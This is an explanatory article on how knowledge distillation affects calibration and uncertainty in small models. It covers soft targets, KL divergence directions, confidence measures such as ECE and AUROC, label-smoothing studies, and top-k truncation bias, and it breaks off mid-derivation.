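# How knowledge distillation changes calibration and uncertainty in small models

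## What distillation copies and how a model's uncertainty is measured

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Developers use it because a good student keeps much of the teacher's accuracy and is much cheaper to run. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the name and the standard method, building on Rich Caruana's earlier work on compressing an ensemble (several models whose predictions are combined) into one small model.

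Many small language models now get their abilities from distillation. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that distilling six of the lighter models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, including Qwen3-8B, took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage training used for the flagship models. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Mistral's Ministral 3 models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, were derived from a 24-billion-parameter model.

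People who deploy such a model often use its confidence to decide which answers to accept, which to check and which to pass to a larger model. This works only if the confidence helps predict the student's own errors. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, warns that distillation transfers accuracy but not necessarily reliability, since the training objective rewards matching the teacher's predictions. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities perfectly would inherit all the uncertainty they contain, but small students do not match them perfectly, and many students never receive them.

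### What the student learns from

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, normally 1. Higher values flatten the distribution. At $T=1$, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

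Ordinary training compares these probabilities with a single correct label, so the target is 1 for one option and 0 for the rest. Distillation in its original form replaces the label with soft targets, the teacher's probabilities for all the options. Soft targets are useful because they also contain information about the wrong answers, which a single label lacks. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an image of a BMW, which a good classifier is very unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck but still many times more likely to mistake for a garbage truck than for a carrot. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, it made 74. Part of the original gap came from the large network's stronger regularisation and distorted training images,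 which the smaller one did without, and the soft targets transferred the benefit of those as well.

For language models the closest equivalent is to train on the teacher's full distribution at every position. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on an earlier family of open models, writes the loss as

$$-\sum_v p_T(v \mid c)\,\log p_S(v \mid c)$$

with $c$ for the preceding text, $v$ for each token in the vocabulary, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ for the probabilities that teacher and student give that token. Mistral trained the Ministral 3 base models on their parent's logits in this spirit. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the distillation loss alone worked better than any weighted mixture of it with ordinary next-token prediction.

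Full distributions take a lot of storage. Ministral 3 has a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, so at two bytes per value one position takes roughly 260 kilobytes, and a trillion positions would take about 260 petabytes. A developer can avoid storing them by running the teacher alongside the student throughout training, but that uses a lot of compute. Developers commonly compromise by keeping only part of each distribution. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) notes that caching only the top $k$ tokens takes storage proportional to $k$ instead of to the whole vocabulary, and that students did worse in earlier experiments when too few tokens were kept.

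*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a related method for Google's successor family. Training samples 256 tokens per position from a vocabulary of 262,000, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It sets the target for every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. An alternative is to keep the discarded probability as one extra "everything else" entry, which, unlike rescaling, gives the student the total probability outside the selection.

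The third kind of training material is text written by the teacher, with no probabilities attached. The student trains as if each sampled token were the correct label. This is often the only option, because many commercial interfaces to closed models do not expose logits, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes. But developers who own the teacher also train students this way. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned existing open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples, without applying reinforcement learning to them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the project's finding that these models outperformed small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning.

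Sampled text reflects the teacher's uncertainty only in aggregate. If a teacher gives a probability of 0.6 to one answer and 0.4 to another, a thousand samples will show roughly that split, but a single sample will show only one answer, with no sign that the probabilities were close.

### Two divergences and two sources of text

When the teacher's probabilities are available, training needs a measure of how far the student's distribution is from them. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is asymmetric and so comes in two directions. With $p_T$ for the teacher, $p_S$ for the student and $v$ running over the vocabulary, forward KL is

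$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

and reverse KL is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}.$$

Forward KL is a sum weighted by the teacher's probabilities, so it is large when the student gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL is weighted by the student's probabilities instead, so it is large when the student puts probability on tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The Gemma 2 loss above equals forward KL plus the teacher's entropy. Because the student cannot change that entropy, minimising the loss also minimises forward KL.

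The choice between forward and reverse KL can determine which of two errors is penalized less. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and two students miss this distribution in different ways. One gives each token a third, and the other gives the first token 0.98 and the remaining two 0.01 each. Forward KL, with natural logarithms, is 0.36 for the even student and 1.59 for the peaked one, because the peaked student gives only 0.01 to one of the teacher's two most likely tokens. Under reverse KL the order switches, with 0.91 for the even student and 0.63 for the peaked one.

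Both divergences are zero only when the student's and teacher's distributions match exactly. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, show that the two produce nearly the same training updates when the distributions are already close. The direction therefore matters when the student starts far from its teacher or is too small to reproduce it. They also treat ordinary training on text as a sampled form of forward KL, with whatever process produced the text as the teacher. On that reading, the DeepSeek students also minimised forward KL, one sampled token at a time.

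Distillation methods also differ in where they get the text on which student and teacher are compared. Off-policy distillation uses text from the teacher or a fixed dataset, while on-policy distillation uses text the student generates, with the teacher supplying probabilities for each next token. Off-policy text can be reused, but a deployed student has to continue its own sentences, including ones that have started to go wrong, and the teacher's text contains few examples of those. On-policy training covers them but requires generating new text throughout training.

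Practitioners tend, out of habit, to pair off-policy text with forward KL and on-policy text with reverse KL. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the two choices separately while distilling 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on three reasoning tasks. With forward KL, average accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% regardless of which model wrote the text and which of two learning rates they used, but with reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%. An apparent effect of on-policy training may thus come from the divergence usually paired with it.

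The Qwen3 recipe first trains the student on responses from the teachers. The student then writes its own responses, and training moves its logits towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. *Qwen3 Technical Report* specifies a KL divergence for this second phase but does not give its direction. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for the smaller vision models.

### Where a confidence score comes from

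A language model has no single confidence. Researchers extract one in several ways, and the results need not agree.

The most direct signal of a model's uncertainty is the probability it assigns to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is the softmax probability of the chosen option. For longer answers, the probabilities of all the tokens can be multiplied, but the product shrinks with length, so many people average the logarithms instead. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, used the probability of the selected option to decide when small models should abstain. On a science benchmark, this worked well for Qwen3-4B but much less well for Gemma-3-4B, whose scores were poorly calibrated for the task. Both models were distilled, but they differ in too many other ways to attribute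 the contrast to their distillation recipes. The contrast does show that distilled models of the same size can differ in how reliable their confidence is.

Token-level entropy uses the whole next-token distribution:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. In the three-token case above, the teacher's entropy is 0.74, the even student's 1.10 and the committed student's 0.11. Researchers usually average entropy over the positions in a text, but this average includes uncertainty that has no bearing on whether the answer is right, such as the high entropy where a model could equally well write "so" or "therefore".

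Sampling consistency avoids this problem by using only final answers. The model answers the same question repeatedly with random sampling, and the score is the share of samples that agree. If 18 of 20 samples end in the same number, the score is 0.9. This requires generating 20 answers instead of one.

Verbalised confidence is a number the model writes out, such as "Confidence: 0.85". It is convenient, and available even when an interface hides the model's probabilities. But because the number is generated as text, a student can copy its teacher's habit of writing "0.95" as it would copy a phrase, regardless of how likely the student is to be right.

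A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that predicts whether a model's answer is correct from the network's hidden states (the vectors it computes between layers) rather than from its output. It is trained on answers already marked right or wrong. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness, but the model's output probabilities and the confidence it states in writing may not reflect that information.

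### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of being right: of all the answers it gives with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

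A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. Huang gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and assigns equal confidence to every label. If the labels are equally common, the classifier is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than guessing.

The Brier score works on single answers and needs no bins. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $a_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

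$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. The score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a change in the score could come from either or both.

Discrimination means that separation by itself, and its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

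$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\,n_W}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

$R$ and $W$ are the sets of right and wrong answers, and $n_R$ and $n_W$ are their sizes. A value of 0.5 means the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The value depends only on the order of the confidences, not on how high they are.

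In selective prediction the system answers when confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$ and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad \mathrm{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]\,(1-a_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}$$

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It lowers risk only if the confidence discriminates.

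Temperature scaling partly corrects poor calibration and takes little computation. It divides all of a trained model's logits by one number, fitted on held-out data, and recomputes the probabilities. The top answer to each question stays the same, and a number above 1 makes the model less confident on every question.

A model can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. For example, three models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.60 to every answer. Model B assigns 0.99 to its right answers and 0.91 to its wrong ones. Model C assigns 0.99 to every answer.

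| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 1 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.5 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing between answers because any threshold either accepts all ten, at a risk of 0.4, or rejects all ten. Model B is badly overconfident. All its answers fall into the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.958 and accuracy is 0.6. Yet a threshold of 0.95 accepts exactly the six right answers, for a coverage of 0.6 and a risk of zero. Someone who trusted B's confidence and set the threshold at 0.90, expecting at most one error in ten, would accept all ten answers, four of them wrong. A scores better than B on both ECE and the Brier score, although B is the only one of the three models whose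 confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones.

The two faults also differ in how easily they can be fixed. B's confidences already rank its correct answers above its wrong ones, so a correction fitted on held-out answers can adjust their level while keeping the AUROC at 1. No such correction can separate correct answers from wrong ones for A and C, because any function of the confidence maps equal confidences to the same value.

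The original distillation experiments contain a similar case. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images used to train a student, which then made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Raising a single number, the student's built-in bias for the class "3", brought the total down to 109 errors, with only 14 on threes. The soft targets for other digits had taught the student what a 3 looks like, and only the overall level of its score for that class was off. (They picked the size of the correction on the test set itself, so the figure of 14 is somewhat flattering.)

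Distillation can have three outcomes for a student's uncertainty. In the first, the uncertainty is preserved, meaning the student is about as well calibrated as its teacher and discriminates about as well. Copying the teacher's confidence scores is not enough to preserve it. A teacher that is right 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.8 is calibrated, but a weaker student that copies the 0.8 and is right 60% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.2.

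Uncertainty is sharpened if probability concentrates on fewer options without a matching gain in accuracy. Entropy falls and ECE rises, but the order of the confidences may stay the same, as in Model B. Uncertainty is erased if confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones and AUROC drops towards 0.5. This can happen even when ECE is excellent, as in Model A, or alongside sharpening, as in Model C. Lowering every confidence in Model C to 0.60 would bring its ECE to zero but wouldn't help identify the four wrong answers.

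## Image classifiers trained on a teacher's softened probabilities

Hinton and colleagues developed distillation largely on classifiers, networks that choose one label from a fixed list. Uncertainty is easier to study in image classifiers than in language models because each image has one answer with one probability, and the student usually receives the teacher's whole distribution. Even so, students often end up with different probabilities from their teachers.

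### The distillation temperature

A good classifier's probabilities are often so close to 0 and 1 that the information about wrong answers hardly affects training. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a probability of $10^{-6}$ for the class "3" and $10^{-9}$ for the class "7". For another 2, these figures might be reversed. The difference reflects the shapes of the two 2s, but it barely changes the loss.

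They train at a temperature $T$ above 1, which raises every ratio between two probabilities to the power $1/T$. At $T=20$, the value they used on MNIST, the 3 gets half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 gets a little over a third as much. For a less confident teacher with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T=1$, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at $T=4$.

Training applies the same temperature to the teacher's logits $v_i$ and the student's logits $z_i$. With $p_i(T)$ and $q_i(T)$ for the resulting probabilities of teacher and student, and $y$ for the correct label, the loss on one image is

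$$L = -(1-\beta)\,\log q_y(1)\;-\;\beta\,T^2\sum_i p_i(T)\,\log q_i(T)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the label, computed at a temperature of 1. The second compares the two softened distributions, and $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the label term. After training, the student runs at $T=1$.

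The $T^2$ is there because softening also weakens the training signal. Without that factor, the derivative of the soft-target term with respect to one of the student's logits is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\bigl(q_i(T)-p_i(T)\bigr)$$

When $T$ is large compared with the logits, $e^{z_i/T}$ is approximately $1+z_i/T$. If there are $N$ classes and each set of logits averages zero, then $q_i \approx (1+z_i/T)/N$ and $p_i \approx (1+v_i/T)/N$, so

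$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{z_i-v_i}{N\,T^2}$$

At high temperatures, doubling $T$ cuts the gradient from the teacher's softened probabilities to about a quarter. Multiplying that gradient by $T^2$ cancels this, so a developer can try different temperatures without also changing how much the labels count.

The last formula is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of the squared difference between the two sets of logits. In the high-temperature limit, distillation therefore matches logits, and an error of a given size counts equally for a likely class and a very unlikely one, whereas at low temperatures errors on unlikely classes hardly count. For example, if the student's logits are 4, 2 and −2 and the teacher's are 4, 2 and 0, the magnitude of the gradient on the third logit, with the $T^2$ factor included, is about 0.014 at $T=1$ and 0.26 at $T=4$, nearly 19 times as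 large.

Raising the temperature gives unlikely classes more weight in the student's training. The teacher's logits for these classes may contain useful information, but they may also be noisy, since the teacher's training barely constrained them. On MNIST, students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, probably because they were too small to also learn from the least likely classes.

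A high distillation temperature does not in itself make the student less confident. If a student matches its teacher exactly at $T=4$, its scaled logits $z_i/4$ differ from the teacher's $v_i/4$ by the same constant for every class, so $z_i$ and $v_i$ also differ by a constant. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so the two models also match at $T=1$. The student in the example therefore gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, as its teacher does. The same argument holds for any pair of temperatures. If the student trains on soft targets alone, temperature can affect its calibration only through mismatches that remain after training.

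### How closely students match their teachers

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found large mismatches between student and teacher predictions. They measured what they call fidelity, mainly the share of test images on which student and teacher choose the same label. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, and ResNet-56, a 56-layer convolutional network. The students saw only the teacher's probabilities and no true labels.

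Distillation worked as intended on the easy task of reading MNIST digits, where a small student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on over 99% of the test set, given enough images to distill on. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 student agreed with its ResNet-56 teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, even with synthetic images added to the training set. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, agreement reached 84.5% at $T=4$ with ordinary cropping and flipping of images. The best alternative, blending pairs of images, raised agreement only to 86%. Even these figures overstate the effect of distillation, since students of a different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much.

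A lack of capacity cannot explain this, because a student with the same architecture as its teacher could in principle copy it perfectly. Stanton and colleagues traced the problem to the training process. In a simplified test with a 20-layer network, a student trained from random weights agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started students from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the blend, training still ended in a poor solution, but at 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

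Stanton and colleagues found that, among students distilled from ensembles, the student that matched its teacher most closely was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. In one experiment, they trained ensembles on half of the CIFAR-100 training images. Students distilled on that same half were more accurate than students distilled on the other half, but they matched the teacher less closely and had a higher expected calibration error (ECE). A likely reason is that a ResNet-56 classifies nearly all its own training images correctly with very high confidence, so its probabilities on those images contain little of the uncertainty in its predictions on new ones.

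The link between fidelity and calibration probably depends on the teacher being an ensemble. Averaging several networks tends to produce better-calibrated probabilities than any one of them alone, so a student that closely copies the ensemble should benefit from that calibration. A student that closely copied an overconfident teacher would be overconfident too.

*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) found a pattern in these mismatches by comparing the probability that student and teacher gave to the teacher's preferred label on each image. In all 18 of its image-classification settings, students tended to be even less confident than their teachers on test images where the teacher's confidence was low, though the effect was faint in some settings. In a few settings, students were also more confident than the teacher where the teacher's confidence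 was high. These differences appeared even when the two networks had the same architecture. In text classification, by contrast, students were sometimes more and sometimes less confident than the teacher where its confidence was low, and they tended to be more confident where it was high.

Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this effect to gradient descent, which learns the strongest patterns in the data first. They prove a version of this for linear regression. After training for time $t$, a model has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of a pattern of strength $\lambda$. A student learns from the teacher's outputs, so the fraction it learns is the teacher's fraction multiplied by the fraction it would have learned from the original labels. Suppose a teacher has learned 95% of a strong pattern and 26% of one a tenth as strong. A student trained for equally long learns 90% of the strong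 pattern and 7% of the weak one. The teacher had already learned 21% of the weak pattern when it reached 90% of the strong one. The student therefore relies more on strong patterns than the teacher did at any point in training.

To connect this with confidence, the researchers assigned wrong labels to 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images. Fitting a wrong label requires weak, idiosyncratic patterns. Teachers had low confidence on those images, and students had even lower confidence. A student with the same architecture as its teacher reached 72.7% test accuracy, compared with the teacher's 69.8%. In this case, the student's exaggerated confidence contained information about which labels to doubt. But the 18 image comparisons compared the student's confidence with the teacher's, not with the correct answers, so they don't show whether calibration or discrimination improved.

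### Teacher calibration and the student's accuracy

If students copy much of their teacher's confidence, a better-calibrated teacher might produce a student that is more accurate or better calibrated. Several papers on the subject tested only accuracy.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, distilling 17 pretrained teachers into each of two small student architectures on CIFAR-100. They measured the teachers' calibration with a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of images in each bin and includes the probabilities of all classes. In linear fits, the teacher's calibration error explained 92% of the variation in student accuracy for one architecture and 90% for the other, while the teacher's accuracy explained only 68% and 56%.

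The 17 teachers differed in architecture as well as calibration, so the correlation alone does not show that calibration was the cause. Kim and colleagues therefore also changed a teacher's confidence without changing its answers, by dividing its logits by 1.5. They applied this temperature scaling only to the teacher, in addition to the usual distillation temperature for both models. Unlike the shared temperature, it changes the target the student is trained to match. The teacher's 0.87 in the earlier example becomes 0.75, and a student that matched it perfectly would give 0.75 in deployment. With standard distillation on CIFAR-100, student accuracy rose by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points in 10 of 11 teacher–student pairs and fell by 0.2 points in the other.

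This is good evidence that an overconfident teacher is a worse one. It is weaker evidence that calibration itself helps, because students did even better when the researchers softened the teacher until it was slightly underconfident. Kim and colleagues suggest that a soft teacher offsets the true labels, which are also part of the loss and always push the student toward full confidence. More accurate teachers do not always produce better students, but *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration* (Yang and Song, 2021) had earlier reported that larger teachers did produce better students once they were calibrated.

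Label smoothing seemed to show the opposite. It is a way of training a classifier that replaces the correct label's target of 1 with a slightly lower value and spreads the rest evenly. With $K$ classes and a smoothing strength $\alpha$, the target for class $k$ is

$$y_k^{\mathrm{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With 100 classes and $\alpha=0.05$, label smoothing assigns a target probability of 0.9505 to the correct class and 0.0005 to each of the others. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found that this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 2.4%, about as much as temperature scaling did. However, teachers trained with label smoothing produced less accurate students. On MNIST, a teacher regularised with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with label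 smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student's was 0.91%.

Label smoothing may make a teacher's soft targets less useful because it pushes the network to treat all wrong classes as equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities then no longer show which handwritten 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. Its confidence in its top answer is about right, but the student can learn less from the probabilities of the other classes.

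Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*. They accepted that smoothing removes information but argued that it also moves similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, further apart inside the network, which makes the hardest distinctions easier to learn. In their experiments, students of teachers trained with label smoothing were about as accurate as other students, or more accurate.

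Shen and colleagues had distilled at $T=1$. In *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) proposed that temperature explained the conflict. Raising the temperature brings the probability of a similar class closer to that of the correct one, so the student's internal representations of the two classes move closer together, undoing the separation that label smoothing created. The team varied temperature and smoothing separately, with ResNet-50 teachers, on ImageNet (a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes) and on a dataset of bird species. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent.

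| Student and dataset | Teacher | $T=1$ | $T=2$ | $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | ordinary | 71.5 | 71.3 | 69.6 |
| | smoothed | 71.6 | 68.4 | 66.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ordinary | 76.5 | 76.2 | 75.4 |
| | smoothed | 77.0 | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| MobileNetV2, birds | ordinary | 81.1 | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| | smoothed | 81.7 | 80.6 | 79.0 |

At $T=1$, the smoothed teacher was at least as good as the unsmoothed one for all three students. At higher temperatures it was clearly worse for the two smaller students, while the choice of teacher made little difference for the ResNet-50 student. Chandrasegaran and colleagues therefore recommend using a temperature of 1 with a smoothed teacher.

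Temperature does not resolve the whole dispute. Müller and colleagues had already distilled their smoothed teachers at $T=1$ on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. The students were no better, and sometimes worse, than the same network trained directly with label smoothing, while students of ordinary teachers at various temperatures did better. Part of the disagreement is over whether to compare teachers at the same temperature or each at its best. In the table's bird experiment, the smoothed teacher produces the better student at $T=1$. When each teacher uses its best temperature, the ordinary teacher's student is slightly better, by 81.9% to 81.7%.

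### Teacher calibration and the student's calibration

The label-smoothing dispute was about accuracy, but Hebbalaguppe, Baranwal and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration Transfer via Knowledge Distillation*, asked whether calibration passes from teacher to student. They also argued that the trouble with smoothed teachers comes from label smoothing, not from calibrating teachers in general. Label smoothing softens every target by the same amount, whether the image is clear or ambiguous. Other training methods adapt the softening to the data, and they argue that these methods preserve the relations between classes.

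The main experiment used CIFAR-100 to distill WRN-40-2, a convolutional network with 2.24 million parameters, into WRN-40-1, which has 0.56 million. The teachers had the same architecture but different training methods. Mixup trains on blended images, and the other named methods change the loss to discourage miscalibration. All figures are percentages.

| Teacher's training | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE | Student's accuracy |
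|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.0 | 15.2 | 69.6 |
| CPC | 10.7 | 9.0 | 70.0 |
| MMCE | 5.6 | 2.0 | 72.1 |
| Mixup | 4.8 | 1.2 | 72.5 |
| AdaFocal | 2.2 | 1.2 | 71.7 |
| MDCA | 1.6 | 1.0 | 71.1 |

The students rank in the same order as their teachers on calibration. The same small network trained on labels alone had an ECE of 11.2% and an accuracy of 70.0%, so distillation from the ordinary teacher made calibration worse and did not improve accuracy. The effect was different for a MobileNetV2 of about the teacher's size. The ordinary teacher slightly improved that student's ECE, from 7.8% to 6.1%, and the MDCA teacher lowered it to 1.5%.

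A text classification test supports their point about label smoothing. A DistilBERT student (a compact language model) had an ECE of 5.3% after learning from a label-smoothed BERT, 1.4% after learning from a temperature-scaled BERT, and 2.7% with no teacher.

A small model can also be calibrated without a calibrated teacher. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues calibrated the small WRN-40-1 directly, reaching an ECE of 1.3% with label smoothing and 2.6% with temperature scaling after ordinary training. Both methods take less compute than distillation, and the best distilled student was little better calibrated and about one percentage point more accurate.

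The paper also contains a theorem that calibrated teachers produce calibrated students and uncalibrated ones cannot. The proof covers linear models with two classes, and what it establishes is narrower than calibration:

$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the student's probability that example $i$ is positive, and $y_i$ is 1 if it is and 0 if not. The equation sets the average probability equal to the share of positives. A very badly calibrated model could still satisfy it, for example by giving 0.9 to five negative examples and 0.1 to five positive ones.

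The claim about uncalibrated teachers also does not hold for real networks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary MobileNetV2 teacher with an ECE of 3.3% produced a student of the same architecture with an ECE of 1.0%. In *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, Mishra (2023) reports training calibrated students from uncalibrated teachers on four image datasets by combining distillation with mixup and similar ways of altering the training images.

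Hebbalaguppe and colleagues found that students tended to be best calibrated when the distillation temperature was 1. But Stanton and colleagues' students matched their ensembles more closely at $T=4$, and students that matched more closely were better calibrated. The difference may come from how confident the teachers were on the training images. Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-56 networks were so confident on them that, at $T=1$, a student distilled from three networks was no better than a student distilled from one. A teacher trained to be less confident already provides soft targets, so a high temperature is less necessary.

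Kim and colleagues measured student calibration for two teacher–student pairs, and their results help explain why a student can be worse calibrated than its teacher. They split ECE into the part from overconfident bins and the part from underconfident bins. Subtracting the underconfident part from the overconfident part gives mean confidence minus accuracy, so mean confidence can be calculated from the reported numbers. In the table, "softened" means they divided the teacher's logits by 1.5, and all figures are percentages.

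| Teacher → student | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's mean confidence | Student's accuracy | Student's mean confidence | Student's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | 75.6 | 86.8 | 75.3 | 86.5 | 11.1 |
| the same, softened | 75.6 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 3.6 |
| ResNet32x4 → ShuffleNetV1 | 79.4 | 88.7 | 72.7 | 89.6 | 16.9 |
| the same, softened | 79.4 | 78.8 | 73.7 | 81.9 | 8.7 |

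With standard distillation, both students' mean confidence was within one percentage point of their teacher's. The WRN-16-2 student was also about as accurate as its teacher, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was about the same. The ShuffleNetV1 student was about as confident as its teacher but nearly seven percentage points less accurate, and its ECE was 16.9%, compared with the teacher's 9.3%.

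Softening the teacher removed most of the first student's calibration error but only about half of the second's. After softening, the ResNet32x4 teacher's mean confidence was slightly below its accuracy, while its student's mean confidence was still eight points above the student's own accuracy. Most of that excess matches the remaining accuracy gap between the two models, as expected when a weaker student copies its teacher's confidence.

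## Pretraining a small language model on stored teacher probabilities

The image students received a teacher probability for every class, at most a thousand numbers per image. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text, would need a probability for every token in the vocabulary at billions or trillions of positions. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) notes that most recent distillation of language models avoids using these probabilities by training on text the teacher wrote. Developers who want the probabilities often run the teacher once, store a small part of each distribution and reuse it for many students. Which part they store strongly affects the student's calibration.

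### Why the most likely tokens look sufficient

Storing a teacher's full distributions for a trillion token positions can take hundreds of petabytes. If each token's index and probability together take six bytes, keeping only the 12 most likely tokens would take 72 bytes per position, or 72 terabytes in all.

Storing only the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens at each position creates an error that does not average out over training, because it has the same direction at every position. The error at any single position seems small, because most of the probability is on a few tokens. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports experiments in which the 256 most likely tokens held about 98% of Llama-3.1-8B's probability, out of a vocabulary of 128,000. No other choice of $K$ tokens comes closer to the teacher's distribution at a single position.

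### How truncation makes the student overconfident

Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), a team at Samsung, analysed this bias in *Sparse Logit Sampling*. Let $t_i$ be the teacher's probability for token $i$ and $p_i$ the student's. With the full distribution, as for the image classifiers at a temperature of 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logit $z_i$ is $p_i-t_i$, which is zero for every token only when the student matches the teacher. Now suppose the developer keeps a set $S$ of the $K$ most likely tokens and sets the target for all others to zero. The kept probabilities add up to $M=\sum_{i\in S}t_i$, which is below 1. Raising $z_i$ lowers every other token's log-probability by $p_i$ per unit, and the loss weights those changes by a total of $M$ instead of 1. The derivative becomes

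$$\frac{\partial L_S}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} M p_i - t_i & \text{if } i \in S\\ M p_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

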